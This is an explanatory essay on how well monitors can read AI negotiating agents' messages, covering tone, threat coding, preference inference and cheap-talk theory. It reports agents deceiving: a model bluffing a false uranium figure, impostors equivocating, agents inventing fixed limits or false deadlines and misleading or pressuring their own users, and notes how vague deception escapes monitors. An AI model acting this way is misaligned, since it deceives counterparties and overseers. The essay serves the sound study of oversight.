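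One message in the game did affect the outcome, but its tone had little to do with that, since a warmer or colder version would have contained the same false number. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2, "I have 25 uranium now and my silo is operational", and offered peace. A launch costs 25 units, and by Ricci's account DeepSeek had 24. GLM, which had 11, replied that the position was credible and accepted a draw. The threat worked because the figure was plausible and GLM couldn't check it. Of 14 peace offers, this was the only one that succeeded.

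Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for signs of hidden roles in a larger set of conversations. They ran 1,100 games of Among Us with agents that all used Llama 3.2. In the game, one or more impostors secretly kill crewmates, then join meetings where everyone discusses whom to throw out. They sorted the agents' remarks by type of speech act, such as directives, which try to get the hearer to do something ("Let's all check Electrical next"), and representatives, which present something as true ("I saw Red in Storage").

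| Share of remarks | Impostors | Crewmates |
|---|---|---|
| Directives | 98.1% | 99.3% |
| Representatives | 1.7% | 0.5% |

Impostors made factual statements, many of them denials and excuses, more than three times as often as crewmates. In a meeting of four agents with one impostor, each agent starts with a 25% chance of being the impostor, and that chance rises to 53% if the agent makes a factual statement. But factual statements are so rare that if each agent speaks three times, only about one meeting in ten will contain any. Otherwise, the impostor and the crew all tell each other what to do. These figures are also imprecise because another model labeled the remarks, and when Milkowski and Weninger ran it three times, it gave the same label every time to only 41% of them.

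Of the agents' remarks classed as deceptive, 91% were equivocations, meaning vague or noncommittal statements, and only 2% were false claims. One example of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." A crewmate who really had been near Storage and seen nothing could say the same. A monitor that looked only for false claims would therefore miss most of the deception. To use vagueness as a signal, it would need to know how often innocent agents are vague.

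Players equivocated more often in games where they threw more people out, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But those games probably also had more meetings, and so more remarks of every sort. Equivocating did not help the impostors win.

Politeness revealed no more about hidden roles than speech acts did. In the Werewolf games of Li and colleagues, 87% of werewolves' remarks were bald, compared with 88% of ordinary villagers'. Werewolves used friendly, positive politeness in 10% of their remarks, and the other roles used it in 5% to 9%. The werewolves' higher rate fits the cheerfulness of human betrayers, but the overall difference between the roles was well within what chance would produce.

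### When one agent changes its tone

Comparing an agent's messages with its own earlier ones removes some of these problems, because the same model should use the same stock courtesies throughout. Evidence from humans also supports this approach. Niculae and colleagues found that shifts in Diplomacy players' politeness were a better sign of an attack than their average politeness over a friendship.

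These studies of models offer little evidence that agents shift in the same way. In Among Us, the impostors' share of factual statements rose by only 0.4 percentage points from one round of meetings to the next. Just before a vote that ejected someone, factual statements made up 1.2% of the impostors' remarks, compared with 1.7% over all the games. Milkowski and Weninger report that impostors became more defensive before these votes, but they base this on a comparison with crewmates, who made a smaller share of factual statements.

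Li and colleagues found a more suggestive pattern: agents on the villagers' side softened their remarks more often when speaking to players they trusted more. The agents rated their trust in each of the other players from 1 to 10. They softened 5% of their remarks to players they rated 1 to 3, 11% to players in the middle, and 33% to players they rated 8 or above. If the effect is real, a drop in an agent's friendliness could mean that it trusts its counterpart less. However, the 33% represents only four of 12 remarks.

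A reader could easily mistake a change of task for a change of attitude. In the same games, agents softened 18% of their recommendations but only 1% of their questions, so an agent that switches from recommending to asking will sound blunter even if its attitude toward its counterpart hasn't changed.

Suppose the buyer's agent has opened every message for two weeks by thanking the seller, and then writes "Confirm $97 by Friday." The agent may have found another supplier, but the change in tone could have other causes. A manager at the manufacturer may have told it to keep its messages short, or the model's developer may have released a new version overnight. The talks may have reached the point where there is a figure to confirm. Models also choose their words with some randomness, so the next message may open with thanks again.

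The seller can't tell from the transcript which of these explanations is right. The sudden change is a reason to look at the latest offers or ask the buyer whether Friday is a deadline, but not to lower the price. The seller's own agent may not react to the new tone. When Li and colleagues reworded players' messages to be blunter or friendlier, the other agents trusted those players as much as before.

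An overseer at the manufacturer can learn more by checking whether anybody changed the agent's instructions or model that day. If nobody did, it can compare the curt message with the agent's earlier requests for confirmation, leaving out greetings and small talk. It can also give the agent the same conversation 20 times and count how often the thanks disappear. If they disappear in two runs, the curt message was probably chance. If they disappear in 19, something in the conversation is causing it, and the overseer can delete the most recent messages one at a time to find out which. Finding the trigger wouldn't show that the agent has a plan, because it might only be responding to a rude message from the seller.

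A steady tone is even weaker evidence of what a negotiator plans to do. Austria thanked Germany warmly just before invading it. An agent told to be warm in every message will still be warm to one seller after placing the order with another.

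## How accurately can software label the moves in a negotiation?

An agent's tone reveals little about its plans, so a monitor may learn more by recording what each message does in the bargaining. Researchers who study human negotiators have long done this by hand, a practice called coding.

Researchers first cut a transcript into units. They then write a codebook, a list of labels with a definition and examples for each, and train people to apply it. Two or more coders label the same passages separately, and the researchers measure how often the coders agree. If they agree often enough, they label the remaining transcripts, which can take months and cost thousands of dollars. A language model can do most of that work, but somebody still has to compare its labels with people's.

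The choice of unit affects the result. If a coder treats the component buyer's whole message as one unit, a single label has to cover both the goodwill in the first sentence and the hint in the second. Coding by sentence separates the two. Coding by "thought unit", which may be only part of a sentence, also separates the deadline in "this week" from the remark about how others have approached their sourcing. But dividing a transcript reliably into thought units takes people almost as long as coding it.

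### From 96% to 30%

*An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts* (Friedman, Cho and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to have a model label negotiation transcripts. The researchers began with a published scheme of 47 codes. They dropped the codes for lying, omission and extreme opening offers, which nobody can apply without knowing the negotiators' private instructions, and merged or removed others until 19 remained. The merging made the scheme less useful for finding threats, because they now shared the label "contentious communication" with criticism, hostility and reminders of power.

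The team then assembled 770 example sentences, each a clear case of one code. Two older models, BERT and BART, given only the names of the codes, labeled about 20% correctly. Claude 2, with the definitions and many of the examples in its instructions, reached 96%. When the team ran Claude 2 on four complete negotiations that people had coded, it matched the human label only 30% of the time.

An example like "That's very generous of you. I accept" is clear without context. But real negotiators break off mid-sentence, leave things out and refer to earlier remarks, and the human coders had used the surrounding conversation to decide how to label each sentence.

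Friedman and colleagues therefore switched to a 13-code scheme from an older study, which came with transcripts that people had already coded. They put five of these transcripts into the prompt and told the model to consider who was speaking and what came just before and after. The match rose to 70%, and to 73% with Claude 3 Opus and further adjustments. It fell to 65% on 12 transcripts from two negotiation exercises that the model had not seen. The real examples probably account for much of the improvement over 30%, but the shorter scheme also makes matching easier.

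A model may label the same sentence differently from one run to the next, so the program coded every unit five times and reported a label only if at least three runs agreed. This filters out unstable labels but not errors the model repeats. The team also translated 27 remarks into Chinese and got the same code for 24 of them. However, these were machine translations of English remarks, so they give little indication of how the model would label hints that a Chinese negotiator wrote.

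### Who is wrong when the labels differ?

The model and the human coder disagreed on 27% of units, and in some of those the human may have been wrong. To check, Friedman and colleagues trained new coders and showed them 100 of the disputed units, each with both labels and no indication of which was the model's. The new coders preferred the model's label 68% of the time. The team added 68% of the disputed 27% to the 73% that had matched, and estimated that the model was right about 91% of the time.

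The same method gave an estimate of 82% for the unfamiliar exercises. The match there was 65%, so the new coders must have sided with the model in only about half of the disputes.

These estimates count every match as correct, although a person and a model can make the same mistake. They also assume that one label is right whenever the model and the first coders disagree. An even split could mean that each was plainly wrong in half of the cases, or that most of the passages fitted both labels equally well. To tell these apart, several people would have to judge the same passage. If they all reject the model's label, it is probably wrong, but if they disagree among themselves, there is no agreed label to compare it with.

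### What counts as threatening language?

More recent codebooks give the model exclusions as well as definitions. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) uses one for a game in which two agents share a stock of materials such as wood and stone. The agents exchange up to five messages each and then buy at the same time, without seeing each other's order. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any material, neither earns a point in that round.

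Under the codebook, a message contains threatening language only if it meets three conditions. The agent must state or imply bad consequences if its partner does not comply, the wording must be "coercive, punitive, ultimatum-like, or pressure-oriented", and the pressure must aim to change what the partner does. Coders should exclude refusals without a threatened consequence, firm but non-coercive preferences, and neutral explanations of the rules. For example, an agent makes a threat if it says it will take all the stone, and ruin the round for both, unless its partner leaves it some, but not if it only points out that ordering too much stone would make both of them lose the round.

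The exclusion for neutral explanations resembles the distinction between threats and warnings, but an explanation of the rules does count if the agent uses it coercively, so the coder must still judge what the agent was trying to do. The first condition is also broader than the usual definition of a threat because it does not require the speaker to cause the bad consequences.

A model applying these rules found threatening language in 68 of 2,880 rounds, or 2.4%. When threats are this rare, the percentage of labels that match is a misleading measure of accuracy. In a sample of 40 rounds, only two had a human label of threatening. A program that never flagged anything would have matched the human labels on 38 of the 40, or 95%, while missing both threatening rounds.

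Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement they observe with the agreement they would expect by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The published figures for the 40 rounds fit a model that flagged both of the human-labelled threats and one other round. In that case, the model and the human agree on 39 of the 40 rounds, or 0.975. If they had flagged rounds at random at the same rates, 5% for the human and 7.5% for the model, they would be expected to agree on 0.05 × 0.075 + 0.95 × 0.925 = 0.8825 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.975 − 0.8825) / (1 − 0.8825), or about 0.79.

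That is a high score, but it depends on two rounds. If the model had missed one of them, kappa would have dropped to 0.47. The sample supports the claim that the model can recognise some threats in this game, but it is too small to estimate reliably how many the model misses.

The same 40 rounds give a better idea of how the model handles commoner labels:

| What the coder looks for | Rounds the human marked | Rounds the model marked | Kappa |
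|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening language | 2 | 3 | 0.79 |
| Retreat from a valuable plan to avoid conflict | 17 | 19 | 0.70 |
| Appeal to fairness | 8 | 11 | 0.66 |
| Public commitment that the agent then breaks | 8 | 9 | 0.63 |
| Unprompted disclosure of private project details | 20 | 29 | 0.45 |
| Repair of a misunderstanding | 6 | 16 | 0.30 |

Yao and colleagues attribute the low score for repairs to the amount of inference involved, since a coder has to see that one agent corrected a mistake and that the other took in the correction. Disclosure requires little guesswork about anyone's state of mind and has a long list of exclusions, yet the model marked it in nine more rounds than the human did. Longer instructions evidently do not guarantee agreement. The table does not show whether the model misapplied the rules or a second person would have agreed with it.

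### Fixed limits and false deadlines

A coder can't tell from the wording alone whether "We can't go below $104" reports a real limit or exaggerates one. Pan and colleagues could tell in their experiments because they had the users' instructions as well as the messages.

The judge was a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its prompt contained the messages between the agents, each agent's exchanges with its user, and a log of offers and acceptances, but no private reasoning. For each agent, the judge labelled each type of behaviour as present, absent, not applicable or impossible to determine. If it labelled a behaviour present, it also gave the turn number, a short piece of evidence and a reason.

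The judge compared the user's original wording with the agent's messages to its counterpart, looking for soft preferences that the agent had presented as fixed limits. This category also includes claims that a concession is impossible or beyond the agent's authority when the user has said otherwise. Pan and colleagues count these tactics separately from misbehaviour because negotiators often consider them legitimate.

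For unsupported urgency, the judge checked claims about deadlines and final chances against the number of turns left, the user's instructions and the earlier messages. Real deadlines and ordinary statements that an offer is firm do not count. In one game, two agents were dividing $100. One agent wanted $65, and its counterpart was offering $10. The first agent warned that "continued small steps" would leave both with nothing, although 30 of the 40 turns remained. The counterpart could have closed the $55 gap on its own by adding $5 on each of its next 11 turns. Still, some coders might read the warning as tough bargaining, which the definition excludes.

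Before choosing a judge, Pan and colleagues compared four models' labels with those one author had given to 229 turns from 20 negotiations. Across the six types of misbehaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 score of 0.90 on individual turns, GPT-5.6 Luna 0.46, GPT-5.6 Terra 0.43 and GPT-5.4 Mini 0.16. Sol scored 0.85 on soft preferences presented as fixed limits.

The weaker models probably misunderstood much of what they read. All four models were given the same turns and the same set of behaviours, and Sol could hardly have matched the author so closely if the passages had been mostly ambiguous. An overseer that uses a smaller judge to save money may therefore lose more than half of this accuracy.

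Sol's score is less reassuring for rare behaviours. Unsupported urgency towards the counterpart occurred in 0.9% of runs with an active user, so 20 typical runs would most likely contain none. Unless the author chose runs with an unusual amount of false urgency, the combined score mostly reflects more common behaviours, such as misreporting an offer to the user. The score also measures agreement with only one person, and another might have labelled some behaviours differently.

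These scores aren't directly comparable to the 73% from 2024. Sol made yes-or-no decisions about a few behaviours, while the earlier model chose one of 13 codes for every remark. Sol also had each user's instructions. A monitor at the manufacturer could check the buyer's "this week" the same way, because it can find out whether anyone set a deadline. The supplier's monitor could apply the same definition but would have nothing to compare the words with.

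Labelling the messages revealed misbehaviour that was not visible in the payouts. In one version of the experiment, the user gave the agent its private information at the start and afterwards replied only "I'll leave it to you." Payouts were practically the same as with no user, down 0.3%. But the share of agents that misbehaved towards their counterparts rose from 2.6% to 3.7%, and 8.6% misled or pressured their own users. Payouts and misbehaviour also changed separately in individual models. With an active user, Claude Sonnet 5 earned only 1.7% more, which could be chance, but its misbehaviour towards counterparts rose from 4.9% of runs to 8.1%. GPT-5.6 Terra earned 9.6% more and misbehaved towards counterparts no more often.

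### Can a model recognise a quiet threat?

A single score for all threats doesn't show how accurately a model labels the subtle ones. Yao and colleagues give two examples of threatening language, and both state the demand and the penalty outright. In one, an agent says it will buy ten units of a material unless its partner commits to buying only four.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent respond to a harmless threat, such as a rival's threat to burn its own money, exactly as it would to a harmful one. They used GPT-4 to help write 101 scenarios, with options to make the threat subtle or obvious and the tone calm or aggressive. These variants could test whether models recognise a threat when it is subtle or calm, but the reported results don't use them.

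Oesterheld and colleagues' way of writing the scenarios is still useful for running that test. In the first drafts, the narrator tended to say that the threat was subtle, which would have given a model the answer. They had GPT-4 replace these comments with the threatener's own words. In one story, a businessman who wants a city contract tells the mayor that somebody "may find it interesting to start a little investigation".

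They also separated subtlety from tone, as a good test should. A model that catches calm, explicit threats but misses calm, subtle ones is failing at inference rather than being misled by the polite tone. The test would also need innocent messages in the same style, since a model that called every vague remark a threat would otherwise get a perfect score.

The experiments they did run suggest the models could usually recognise an openly worded threat. In their three-step method, a model first decides whether a text contains a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to that version. The responses were very close to the same models' responses to ordinary threats, which would be surprising if the first step had often failed. GPT-3.5 was an exception because it often refused to do the rewriting. The method also had little effect on responses to scenarios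 that involved burning money without any threat, including some that used the word "threatening" about a bush fire.

Recognising the form of a threat is only part of understanding it. In preliminary trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. An example is a threat to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas unless someone suspends a campaign. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the models had read few such threats, because people who make threats usually have reason to think they will work. The researchers had to add explicit instructions to ignore harmless threats. A model that relies on the pattern "do this or I will do that" could flag the pizza threat and overlook the component buyer, who never uses that pattern.

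Li and colleagues' software did poorly on off-record remarks, which is more direct evidence of how well software recognizes hints. But a trained person who didn't know the speaker's private rating might also have missed some of those remarks.

### Coding the buyer's message

Suppose several trained coders apply Yao and colleagues' rules to the buyer's message. In it, the buyer expressed confidence about finding a figure, then said that if this proved difficult this week, it "would naturally want to see how others have approached their sourcing".

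They should easily accept the third condition, that the pressure aims to change what the partner does, because the seller has just asked for $104 and the message gives it a reason to lower the price. Most will also accept the second condition. Few would call the wording coercive or punitive, but it only has to be "pressure-oriented", and a time limit attached to an "if" probably qualifies.

The coders would disagree about the first condition, which requires a stated or implied bad consequence. One coder reads the last clause as a reference to other suppliers, which implies that the seller may lose the order. Another reads it as a reference to industry benchmarks, sees no penalty, and could cite "naturally" as a sign that the exclusion for neutral explanations applies. Because a threat must meet all three conditions, the first coder records one and the second does not.

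If six of ten coders label a move a threat and four do not, two coders picked at random will agree only 47% of the time (21 of the 45 possible pairs). A model can match at most six of the ten, by giving the majority's answer. An evaluation that used one randomly picked coder's label as the truth would still mark that answer wrong 40% of the time, and no model could do better.

The model would be misreading the message if it labelled it an acceptance, or wrote that the buyer was asking how the seller buys its own materials. No trained coder would defend either reading. Researchers can check for such errors by asking the model what the seller stands to lose, and when, before asking for a label. A model that can explain both defensible readings and chooses the less popular one has understood the message.

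They can also find out why the coders disagree by giving all ten another fact, such as that the buyer asked another supplier for a quote on Tuesday. If nine now call the message a threat, the first split came mainly from missing facts, which a monitor might be able to obtain. If the split remains at six to four, the coders probably differ over what "implied" means, and the codebook needs a clearer rule.

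That rule could break the label into smaller ones. Almost everyone would agree that the buyer mentions a time, refers to other firms' purchasing and links the two with "if". If the codebook defined any message with those three features as a threat, kappa would go up. But coders would then also agree on the wrong label for a buyer who really did want to see some benchmark prices.

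## Can a reader recover what each side wants?

A monitor can correctly label a buyer's message as a threat without identifying how much the buyer would pay or whether it cares more about the price or the delivery date. Usually nobody can check a guess about these, because the other side doesn't disclose them. Researchers therefore invent negotiations and assign each side its priorities and reservation value beforehand.

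### Friendly deals with an answer key

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 40 scenarios of this kind for *Mind or Message?*, each a job offer or a supply contract with five issues to settle. Each side has a private table showing how many of its 100 points depend on each issue. The two sides want opposite things on one issue and the same thing on another. For example, both might want early delivery, the buyer because it is short of parts and the seller because its warehouse is full. Two more issues matter much more to one side than to the other, so each side can give way where it cares less. The last issue matters little to either side.

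Two families of language models, which the paper doesn't name, negotiated each scenario four times. Each family played each role twice, once told to describe its priorities truthfully and once allowed to misrepresent them.

A friendly agreement is poor evidence that either agent understood the other. The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of the 160 negotiations, after about six turns on average, but in 153 of the 154 deals, one side could have done better without hurting the other. The agents also missed the issue on which they wanted the same thing in 76.6% of their deals, while a random choice among the deals acceptable to both would have missed it about 75% of the time. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found that many human negotiators also fail to notice when their interests are fully compatible.

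Li and colleagues then froze the transcripts and had a model read each one from both sides' positions. The model reported what the other party wanted most, how that party ranked the issues, the lowest score that party would accept, and its own confidence. They ran nine versions of the task for each of the 320 positions, or 2,880 probes in all. Every version kept the same offers, but some changed the tone of the messages or the model's own interests. Random guessing would identify the other party's top priority 20% of the time.

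| The reader | Named the top priority correctly |
|---|---|
| Addressed as one of the negotiators | 51.2% |
| Addressed as an outsider | 53.8% |
| An outsider whose own priorities matched the party's | 66.6% |
| An outsider whose own priorities ran the other way | 51.6% |
| A negotiator reading the party's messages in an assertive style | 52.5% |
| A negotiator reading them in an accommodating style | 47.2% |

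The ordinary outsider did much better than chance but was still wrong nearly half the time. It did about as well as the reader addressed as a negotiator, and Li and colleagues conclude from this that taking part in a negotiation gives no advantage. But the same model answered every probe, so the comparison only tests whether that model does better when told it took part than when told it didn't.

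Readers did worse on reservation values, which they missed by about 23 points out of 100. The true figure was always 30% of the party's best possible score, or about 30 points, so always answering 50, without reading the transcript, would have missed by only 20. Most of the estimates were too high. When a label described the party as senior, the estimates rose by 1.10 points and the error rose by 1.09, which could hardly happen unless nearly all of them were already above the true value. The estimates were probably too high because the agents settled well above their limits and the transcripts didn't show how much less they would have accepted. An agent that trusted such estimates would think its counterpart was closer to walking away than it was, and might concede too much.

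### Readers who see their own priorities

The two outsiders in the middle of the table read identical transcripts and differed only in their own private points. If they had relied on the transcript alone, they would have given the same answers, but their accuracy differed by 15 percentage points. A reader whose priorities match the other party's can be right just by assuming that others want what it wants, which psychologists call projection. By a rough calculation, the two scores are consistent with a reader that copies its own top priority 15% of the time and otherwise reads the transcript with 61% accuracy.

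This is stronger evidence of a fault in the reader than the 53.8% score, which might only mean that the transcripts didn't contain the answer. Changing the reader's own interests adds no information to a transcript.

The problem could easily affect a monitor at the manufacturer. Its instructions may include the company's priorities so that it can check the company's own agent, and if it also has to judge what the supplier wants, it may attribute those priorities to the supplier. Li and colleagues suggest making the reader commit to a view of the other party before it sees its own table, though they haven't tested this. An overseer could check for projection by running the monitor twice on the same transcript with different priorities in its instructions.

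Tone mattered less. When a model rewrote the party's messages in an assertive or an accommodating style, keeping every claim and figure, accuracy was 5.3 points higher with the assertive style. Perhaps the importance of a deadline is easier to rank when the message says "We need delivery by June" than when it says "We would prefer June, if possible". Tone may have changed more answers than the 5.3-point difference suggests, because answers that became correct would offset any that became wrong.

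The readers' stated confidence was little help in deciding which answers to trust. It averaged 0.537 when they identified the top priority correctly and 0.520 when they didn't. Average confidence roughly matched the readers' accuracy, which was a little over half. But confidence always stayed between 0.35 and 0.65, so an overseer that acted only on answers with confidence above 0.7 would never have acted.

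Li and colleagues also asked the reader what the other party believed about the reader's own priorities. Its answer matched the other party's stated belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. They conclude that agents are better at following the conversation than at working out what the other party is thinking. But the same model gave both answers, so it was in effect predicting itself, and the match may show only that it reads a transcript consistently.

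Relying on one reader model also limits the other findings, and another model might project less. Only two families of models wrote the transcripts. The tasks were invented and very regular, and they lacked the history that a real buyer and supplier share. No people took the reading test, so it is unclear how much better than 54% an experienced purchasing manager would do, if at all.

### What words add to offers

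Before language models, programs that estimated an opponent's priorities mostly used its offers. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that also uses the opponent's statements. The program starts with a list of possible sets of priorities and updates the probability of each after every offer and statement. It assumes that the more a party cares about an issue, the more likely it is to stress it. For example, a party that gives delivery 40% of its total weight would have a 40% chance of saying that delivery matters, and one that gives it 20% would have a 20% chance. Hearing the statement therefore doubles the odds that the opponent has the first set of priorities rather than the second.

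In 500 negotiations among six parties over a sports facility, adding the parties' words reduced the average squared error from 189 to 159. The error for the environmental group's preferences fell from 324 to 201, but the error for the mayor's rose from 112 to 159. The program also treats every statement as sincere and doesn't estimate reservation values, so it would have trouble with a buyer that stresses delivery to get a concession on price.

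Offers can also be poor evidence, because agents don't always bargain for what they want. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate ten terms of a car sale. The final price was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price, but it closely followed the first price anyone proposed. If a buyer that cares a lot about price pays the same as one that hardly cares, a reader can't tell them apart by the price.

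Agents in these negotiations still guessed each other's priorities better than chance, and those given a ranked list of the other side's priorities guessed more accurately. They rarely used this knowledge to their advantage. On a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal, sellers' average score fell from 0.446 when neither side had a list to 0.402 when only the seller had one, while buyers' average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The sellers seem to have used the list to please the buyer. A reader who took every concession as a sign that the seller cared little about that term would have misjudged the seller.

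### When is talk believable?

A program that assumes sincerity will work only where negotiators have reason to be sincere. Since the 1980s, economists have studied when they do, and *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains the main idea. Talk that is free and binds nobody can still be informative, even among people who lie whenever it benefits them, because a misled listener may do something that hurts the speaker too. A supplier that makes only steel brackets gains nothing by persuading the buyer to order plastic ones. But a buyer wants the seller to think its limit is low whatever the limit is, so a careful seller learns nothing from "We can't go above $95" alone.

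Most bargaining falls between these cases, and Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed this middle range in *Strategic Information Transmission*. To take an invented example, suppose a supplier can make anywhere from 0 to 100 units a day, with every figure equally likely, and the buyer will order whatever it expects the supplier can make. The supplier would like an order 10 units above its capacity, which it could fill with overtime, but a much larger order would incur penalties. If the buyer believed exact figures, the supplier would add 10. The buyer would learn to subtract 10, so the supplier would add 20, and exact figures would soon mean nothing.

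A vaguer claim can still be believable. Suppose the supplier says only "small" or "large". The buyer takes "small" to mean a capacity below 30 and orders the average, 15. It takes "large" to mean above 30 and orders 65. A supplier with a capacity of 20 wants an order of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "small". The dividing line is at 30 because a supplier with that capacity wants an order of 40, exactly halfway between 15 and 65. If suppliers wanted 25 units more than their capacity instead of 10, the dividing line would fall to zero, and all of them would say "large".

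Crawford and Sobel proved that when talk is informative in their model, the speaker always in effect reveals only which range the truth lies in. They also showed that talk can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. Condorelli and Furlan found a similar tendency in simulated learning agents, according to *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026). A negotiator may therefore be vague because a range is the most precise claim the listener can believe, rather than for the sake of tact or deniability.

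The readers in *Mind or Message?* did better at inferring priorities than reservation values. This may be partly because sharing priorities helps both sides see which issues to trade, while a side gains nothing by revealing the worst deal it would accept.

The theory also permits an outcome in which the listener ignores every message, so the speaker has no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd for people who share a language. In their view, listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They add that people lie less than the theory predicts.

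Even talk about price can be credible if people for whom it is untrue have less to gain from saying it. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) studied millions of online bargaining exchanges in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*. They argue that some sellers use round prices to show that they will accept less in order to sell faster. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. A patient seller has little reason to copy the signal, because it would attract lower offers.

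### Firm buyers and their imitators

The component buyer has offered $90, then $94, then $95. Suppose there are two kinds of buyer. A firm one will pay $97 and no more, while a flexible one would go to $101. Before the offers, the seller thinks each kind is equally likely. It also knows from experience that a firm buyer makes shrinking offers like these with probability 0.8 and a flexible one with probability 0.4. (These figures are invented too.) By Bayes' rule, the chance that this buyer is firm is now

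(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3

The offers have taught the seller something, but even a perfect reader would be wrong about one such buyer in three.

Flexible buyers have a reason to pass as firm, because a seller that takes them for firm will settle at $97, which saves them $4 a unit. If they learn to make shrinking offers as often as firm buyers do, the 0.4 in the formula becomes 0.8 and the chance that the buyer is firm returns to one half. Economists call it pooling when different types behave alike in this way. Even a more capable reader couldn't tell them apart, because the transcripts of the two kinds of buyer would no longer differ.

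Pooling can also hurt the firm buyers, who are telling the truth. As noted earlier, a seller with a reservation value of $92 should settle at $97 if the chance of losing the buyer by holding out is above about 44%. Suppose only 30% of buyers are firm. Without imitation, seeing shrinking offers raises the chance that the buyer is firm to 46%, so the seller settles. If all the flexible buyers imitate the firm ones, the chance stays at 30%, so the seller holds out for $101 with every buyer and loses the firm ones.

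Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, built a theory of bargaining on this kind of imitation. In their model, a few bargainers are stubborn by nature and always demand the same share and refuse anything less. Flexible bargainers pretend to be stubborn, and each waits for the other to give in, which wastes time for both. Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, recreated the model in a laboratory with stubborn bargainers among the players, and the other participants did imitate them.

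Shrinking steps may still be informative among people, since only 6% of the professionals in the concession study chose them. Imitation could spread faster among agents, because an operator can give thousands of them the same advice by adding a sentence to their instructions.

### How much could a perfect reader know?

Low scores on a reading test can come from a weak reader or from weak evidence. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by having 13 models bargain over a price with a program the researchers had written. The program had a hidden reservation value, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Another model put the program's moves into words. Since the researchers knew exactly how the program chose its offers and hints, they could calculate what a perfect reader would believe after each round.

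The researchers then had some of the models replay the same negotiations, first with those probabilities and then with the truth. For Claude Opus 4.6, the probabilities closed 18% of the gap between its earnings and those of the best strategy the researchers could compute. Learning the truth closed another 53%. Most of the gain from better information was therefore unavailable to any reader. The rest of the gap came from how the model played once it knew the truth.

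For Claude Opus 4.7, the probabilities closed only 1% of the gap. That doesn't prove it had read the program well, because it may have failed to make use of the probabilities. There is direct evidence that the models read imperfectly, since the error in every leading model's stated beliefs stayed flat or grew over ten rounds, even though each round added another offer and message.

Every model also did worse on average when messages hinted at the program's stance than when they revealed little, though for four of the 13 models the difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues report that warm hints led the models to concede too much. The models would have earned more if they had paid less attention to the hints, which are the part of the message a monitor would most want to interpret.

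### Messages that change play anyway

Messages can affect what agents do even when they reveal little about what anyone wants. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested small versions of four open models, Gemma 2, Granite 3.3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of one of four simple games, choosing A or B each time. The games ranged from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, to Harmony, where cooperating is always best. In half of the 19,200 pairs, the agents exchanged one-sentence messages before each choice, which were not binding and could be false.

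Agents changed their choice from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. They also earned more on average with messages in all four games. Messages made play clearly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting (such as business or international relations) that were compared, and clearly less steady in five.

Steadier play isn't necessarily easier to predict. Without messages, more than nine in ten Qwen agents switched every round, so a reader who noticed the pattern could have predicted them perfectly. Messages replaced this pattern with another regular one that had higher payoffs.

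It is also unclear how much the agents were responding to what the messages said. When Lorè and colleagues replaced the partner's latest message with unrelated text, it steadied Falcon about as much as the real message had. The real message steadied Qwen nearly twice as much as the unrelated text did. But the same unrelated text made all four models less steady when the prompt attributed it to the partner, so they were not reacting only to the extra words.

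These are small models playing simple games, and larger ones may respond differently in a price negotiation. But if the seller's agent drops to $102 right after the buyer's hint, a monitor shouldn't conclude that the hint revealed anything true about the buyer's limit.

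## What does checking words against actions add?

A polite buyer may disclose little about its limit, but sometimes it says what it will do. If the component buyer writes "Hold $102 until Friday and we'll order 1,000 units", a monitor can restate the message as a proposal that the seller hold its price and the buyer place an order, without judging the buyer's tone or guessing its priorities. Before Friday, the monitor can assess whether the buyer would profit from not ordering if the seller held the price, and after Friday it can check whether the order arrived.

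The seller can check the buyer's incentives in time to act, but this shows only that the buyer would be tempted. The seller can also check what the buyer did, though it may have turned away another customer by then. Researchers have tried both checks on the game Diplomacy, where every player's orders are recorded and a program can estimate each order's value.

### Turning a message into a proposal

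In one Diplomacy message, England tells Germany that it can take St Petersburg from Russia if it gets into Sweden, and adds, "I will support you there." A player looking at the board knows that the message refers to the German fleet in the Skagerrak and the English fleet in Norway. A program has to work that out, along with who is promising what.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, trained software to translate remarks from human Diplomacy games into a notation that records who will do what, and where. Annotators first translated 8,878 remarks by hand. Half contained no move, such as "Lemme think about your idea". Of the rest, only 598 gave every detail, and the others left out something like the type of unit or its location. After training, the software scored 66.6 out of 100 for overlap with the annotators' versions, up from 22.8 for a parser that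 had never seen Diplomacy messages. Any check that relies on these translations will therefore miss some of what the players said.

### Bait, Switch and Edge

CTRL-D, the lie detector in *Should I Trust You?*, looks for proposals that are too good to be true. It measures how good a proposal is using the value function from CICERO, a program Meta built to play Diplomacy. This function, written u, estimates how well a player will do from the current position if the players make certain moves.

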